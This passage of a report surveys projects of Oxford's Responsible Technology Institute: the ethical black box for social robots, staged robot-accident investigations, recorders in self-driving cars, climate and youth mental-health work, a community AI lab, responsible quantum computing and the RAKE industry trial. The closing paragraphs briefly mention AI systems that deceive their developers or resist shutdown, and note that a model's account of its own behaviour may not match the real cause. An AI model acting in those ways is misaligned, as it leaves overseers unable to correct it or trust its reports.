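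| ResQCCom: quantum computing | By early 2023 | Quantum Computing and Simulation Hub | Oxford | Led, with EY |
| RAKE: responsible innovation in companies | December 2023 – November 2025 | Responsible AI UK (RAI UK) | Oxford | Led |

### Robots and the ethical black box

RoboTIPS dealt with "social" robots, which work among people, such as care robots and robot toys. The roboticist Alan Winfield was its co-investigator, according to UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*. A factory robot usually works inside a safety cage and has trained operators, while a care robot may share a home with a frail person who has had little more preparation than they would for using a vacuum cleaner. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) therefore expected accidents to be much more common with social robots.

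The ethical black box records a robot's sensor readings, decisions and motor commands, and stamps each record with the date and time. The team wanted the box for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, to store camera images, sound, joint positions, speech, battery level, internet connection, location and the main decisions of the robot's AI. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so that it cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

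*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a draft open standard, free for any manufacturer to use. It sets out a common format for the records, including a field for each decision and the reason for it. But that field is optional, as are those for sensors and motors, so each record of the robot's operation needs little more than times and a checksum, a number that helps detect corrupted data. This lets very different robots share a format, but a manufacturer could also follow the draft and omit what an investigator most needs.

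Investigators try to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They first collect the recorder's data, interview witnesses and examine the scene. They then establish the facts and draw a graph that links each event to its causes. To check a link, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. Finally, they recommend changes.

The 2020 paper describes a fictional accident investigation. Rose, an older woman, falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot does not raise the alarm. The robot's recorder shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home, and that its sensors were producing faulty data. The recorder does not show why the sensors were faulty, but a cleaner mentions wiping the robot with disinfectant every week. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause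 the fall, but that disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose's alarm bracelet would not have helped either, because it also depended on the hub. The investigators recommend a backup connection and tell the cleaner to stop using disinfectant on the robot.

The cleaner's evidence also shows why such investigations don't assign blame. She might not have mentioned the disinfectant if she had expected to lose her job over it. Aviation rules reserve investigators' evidence for improving safety so that people can speak openly, and Winfield and his colleagues wanted the same for robots. The recorder doesn't provide this protection without such rules, since a log used to fix a robot could also be used to sue its operator.

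### A mock accident

The RoboTIPS team tested its methods on staged accidents. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* describes the first tests, online interviews in which volunteers played witnesses to the aftermath of Rose's fall. In February 2024, the fellowship's last month, the team staged an accident with a real robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. A volunteer playing "Paul", a warehouse worker, wore a powered frame that helps the arms lift. Paul argued with his supervisor, "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and in the story a box fell on him when the frame stopped responding. The team did cut the frame's power, but for safety it waited until he was not moving a box. Two investigators,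 who knew only what type of robot was involved, then interviewed the characters and read the data from the recorder, which stored 12 values once a second.

The manager suspected that Paul had been too upset to control the frame properly. The data supported Paul. Every value dropped to zero when he fell, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the frame had lost power. They were less sure about the first accident. The recorder showed no arm movement during the argument, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but a fault had prevented it from storing data from the muscle sensors. Among other changes, the investigators recommended a fail-safe so that a power cut could not freeze the frame while it carried a load.

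Winfield and his colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but they also recommend a regular "heartbeat" signal because a row of zeros could mean that the recorder itself had failed. The second point is more convincing. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret and asked for a tool to display them. In hindsight they would have read the log before the interviews, though they warned that a log can mislead because it records only part of what happened.

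The exercise showed that people outside the robot's design team could use the recorder to settle a disputed account. It did not compare them with investigators who had no recorder, so it could not show how much the data improved their conclusions. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had also co-written the 2020 framework, so the test was not fully independent.

### Self-driving vehicles

The RTI applied the same idea to autonomous vehicles (AVs) in RoAD (Responsible AV Data). Jirotka led the one-year project, which began in April 2021, according to the University of Oxford's *RoAD (Responsible AV Data)*. Rules on recorders in self-driving cars already existed, so the team asked whether the recorders would store what an investigator needs.

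United Nations regulations describe two types of recorder. One saves data around a crash, after a trigger such as an airbag opening or a sudden change of speed. The other runs continuously and records events such as the driver taking over from the automated system. Neither has to store location, sound or video. The Responsible Technology Institute's *RoAD (Responsible AV Data)* warns that this may be too little to investigate collisions and near misses with pedestrians or cyclists. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a car and falls without touching it, the crash recorder may not be triggered.

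The team interviewed about 20 people, including insurers, police, lawyers, a manufacturer and a former air accident investigator. It added horse riders to its original list after a public event. The interviews led the team to include a near miss in its simulator tests and drew its attention to the energy needed to store so much data. Ten Holter, Kunze and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible innovation; responsible data. A case study in autonomous driving*, say that these conversations made the results substantively different, but acknowledge that nobody had set a measure of success for the project's responsible innovation work. They recommend that funders who require such work also assess it.

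RoAD also included a survey of 317 people in the UK in early 2022, reported in *I can do anything with my AV data* (Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues, 2024). About 95% thought that cars should record data for insurers' accident investigations, and 94% wanted the police to use the data after an incident involving the vehicle. Support fell to 75% for using the data to investigate unrelated crimes, and 74% opposed commercial uses such as advertising. Most respondents did not know that a car could record sound and video inside the cabin. The participants were paid members of an online panel, and the researchers call for a larger and more representative study.

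These answers conflict with the no-blame principle behind the ethical black box. Respondents wanted the data used both to make cars safer and to establish who was at fault, and the RTI's RoAD page lists both as benefits of a recorder. An independent safety body, which 87% thought should have access to the data, could run no-blame investigations. But engineers and operators would still know that the police and insurers might see the same records.

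RAILS (Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems) followed in January 2022, led by Kunze at Oxford with researchers at York, Leeds and University College London. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (RAILS)*, the project extended RoAD from data to processes such as risk assessment, and from cars to drones. It studied how roads and other surroundings change after a system goes into use, and how a system that keeps learning changes itself. A car involved in an accident may therefore behave differently from the version a regulator approved.

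In June 2022 the team held a workshop with a law firm and companies including AWS, the RTI's original donor, and Oxbotica, which develops self-driving software. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Responsible AI* reports that participants worried that the public believes machines don't make mistakes. They cited the Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of British sub-postmasters were taken to court because others assumed that the accounting software was correct. Engineers expect failures, but if the public expects perfection, it may lose trust after the first serious accident. But making self-driving cars much safer than human drivers could make them too expensive for older and disabled people, who might benefit most. The team hoped that openness about errors and less hype would eventually make self-driving cars "boring", as flying has become.

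RAILS had four planned outputs, which Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project* lists:

- a "map" of how the public and experts understand responsibility
- a cloud-based model for working out what caused an autonomous system's behaviour
- a safety case, or structured argument that a system is safe, for systems that keep learning
- rules that regulators could adapt as a system changes

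RAILS also helped fund technical research. *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (2023) tests methods for inferring cause and effect from observations of drivers. An investigator could use such a method to judge whether one car's braking made another swerve. The RTI's and ORI's accounts of RAILS describe its aims and early discussions but do not report a finished safety case or set of rules.

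### Climate, young people and a library

From 2021 the RTI also joined projects that had little to do with robots. PARIS-DE examined the carbon emissions of digital technology and aimed to produce a design framework that would keep new products within the Paris climate agreement. Lancaster led the project, with Oxford, Sussex and King's College London as partners. Jirotka co-led the work of taking its findings to companies and policymakers. The subject overlapped with RoAD, whose team had found that a single self-driving car could generate enormous amounts of data.

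The second project, Adolescence, Mental Health and the Developing Mind (AMHDM), studies how young people cope with risks online and develops digital treatments. Nottingham leads it with seven other institutions, and the Responsible Technology Institute (RTI) says Jirotka's role is to support responsible innovation. In November 2025 the RTI reported on a conference in London with the Digital Youth Programme, which is probably the same research under a newer name, since both deal with digital risk, resilience and treatment.

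The RTI played a larger part in a community lab on AI at the Upper Norwood Library Hub in south London. Salvini led it with Jirotka, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, paid for it. According to Upper Norwood Library Hub's *Unlocking the potential for community decision-making on AI*, all five planned sessions took place between March and September 2023. The first four covered young people and AI, self-driving vehicles, quantum computing, and mental health chatbots. An expert spoke at each for half an hour and took questions. Residents then discussed in groups what they wanted from the technology, what their community could do and what government should do. The fifth session was a panel with councillors and activists.

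A councillor who attended the panel later raised AI at a council meeting, asking that it not make inequality worse and that people check its decisions. The lab also featured in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to the University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance*. These effects are modest, but outsiders can trace them. The project had "community decision-making" in its title, but the residents gave their views and left the decisions to others. The library's account gives no attendance figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the neighbourhood took part.

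### Quantum computing

The RTI has worked on quantum computing more continuously than on any other subject. The group had already led the responsible innovation work in the NQIT research hub. A later university-funded impact study examined how far people in quantum computing had adopted responsible innovation methods.

The RTI then began ResQCCom (Responsible Quantum Computing Communications) with the consultancy EY. Ten Holter led the project with help from Philip Inglesant, and the Quantum Computing and Simulation Hub, NQIT's successor, funded it. On 6 June 2024 the department and EY announced a white paper on responsible quantum computing. EY can take such ideas to its business clients, but it has a commercial interest in the subject because it also sells them advice.

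Oxford now leads a newer hub, QCI3 (Quantum Computing via Integrated and Interconnected Implementations), while recent quantum computing news from the Responsible Technology Institute (RTI) has been about professional workshops. Its 2024 workshop at IEEE Quantum Week was about putting responsible quantum computing into practice. The RTI called its report on the event "from theory to practice" and its 2026 workshop "Responsible Quantum In Practice". This shift towards practice makes sense as quantum computers come closer to commercial use.

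### AI in companies and in law

Through RAKE (Responsible Innovation Advantage in Knowledge Exchange), the institute acted on its stated mission to work with industry. Jirotka led the project, Ten Holter was on the team, and the partners included Warwick and Nottingham. Its aims were to review the available training and tools for responsible innovation, find the gaps and help companies that work in areas with little regulation.

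Its main experiment was with Kainos, a digital services company with nearly 3,000 employees. RAI UK's *RAKE* describes four months of work with the company's delivery managers, who run software projects for clients. The managers completed a survey, attended workshops and then spent eight weeks using a set of cards in their normal work. They reported back each week and completed a second survey at the end. The cards cover 16 aspects of responsible innovation, each with questions and suggested actions. The FRRIICT team's grid also has 16 cells, which suggests that the cards came from it.

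Kainos later held its own workshops, where staff worked out how to fit the cards into agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles. This is some evidence that the company found the cards worth keeping. But Kainos's senior managers already supported responsible innovation, so a reluctant company might respond differently. RAI UK describes the trial's stages but doesn't give the survey results or say whether the cards changed any product. The RAKE team was also surveying other companies to see whether the lessons applied more widely.

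The RTI contributed much less on AI law. Jirotka and Grieman appeared in a June 2025 *New Statesman* supplement on whether the UK needs an AI Act, and the RTI posted about it on 20 August. This was public commentary rather than a funded project, but it fits the RTI's aim of advising policymakers.

### Which subjects grew, and which ended?

The RTI led most of the projects on robots, vehicles and quantum computing, where its staff already had expertise. It moved into climate and mental health mainly as a partner that brought responsible innovation to other universities' research. The projects on robots and vehicles had all ended by mid-2024, and RAKE ended in November 2025. The RTI's three latest news posts are about quantum computing, young people and AI law. This suggests a shift away from robots, but news posts are a rough measure of research.

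The RTI also tried to influence different groups of people over time. RoboTIPS designed a device for engineers and investigators. The community lab was for residents, while ResQCCom and RAKE were for businesses. Throughout, the researchers relied on interviews, workshops and realistic scenarios, much as the FRRIICT team had.

Little of this work deals with the risks that most concern researchers who study advanced AI. The project descriptions do not mention systems that deceive their developers, resist being switched off or help people build weapons. RAILS comes closest, because learning after approval causes problems with advanced AI as well as with cars.

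The ethical black box could also help, but only if it records the system's decisions accurately. A simple robot can log which programmed rules it followed, but a large neural network has no such rules to log, and its explanation of its behaviour may not match the real cause. Accident investigation also depends on being able to learn from one failure before the next. This has worked well in aviation, but it would be of little use after a catastrophe people could not recover from.
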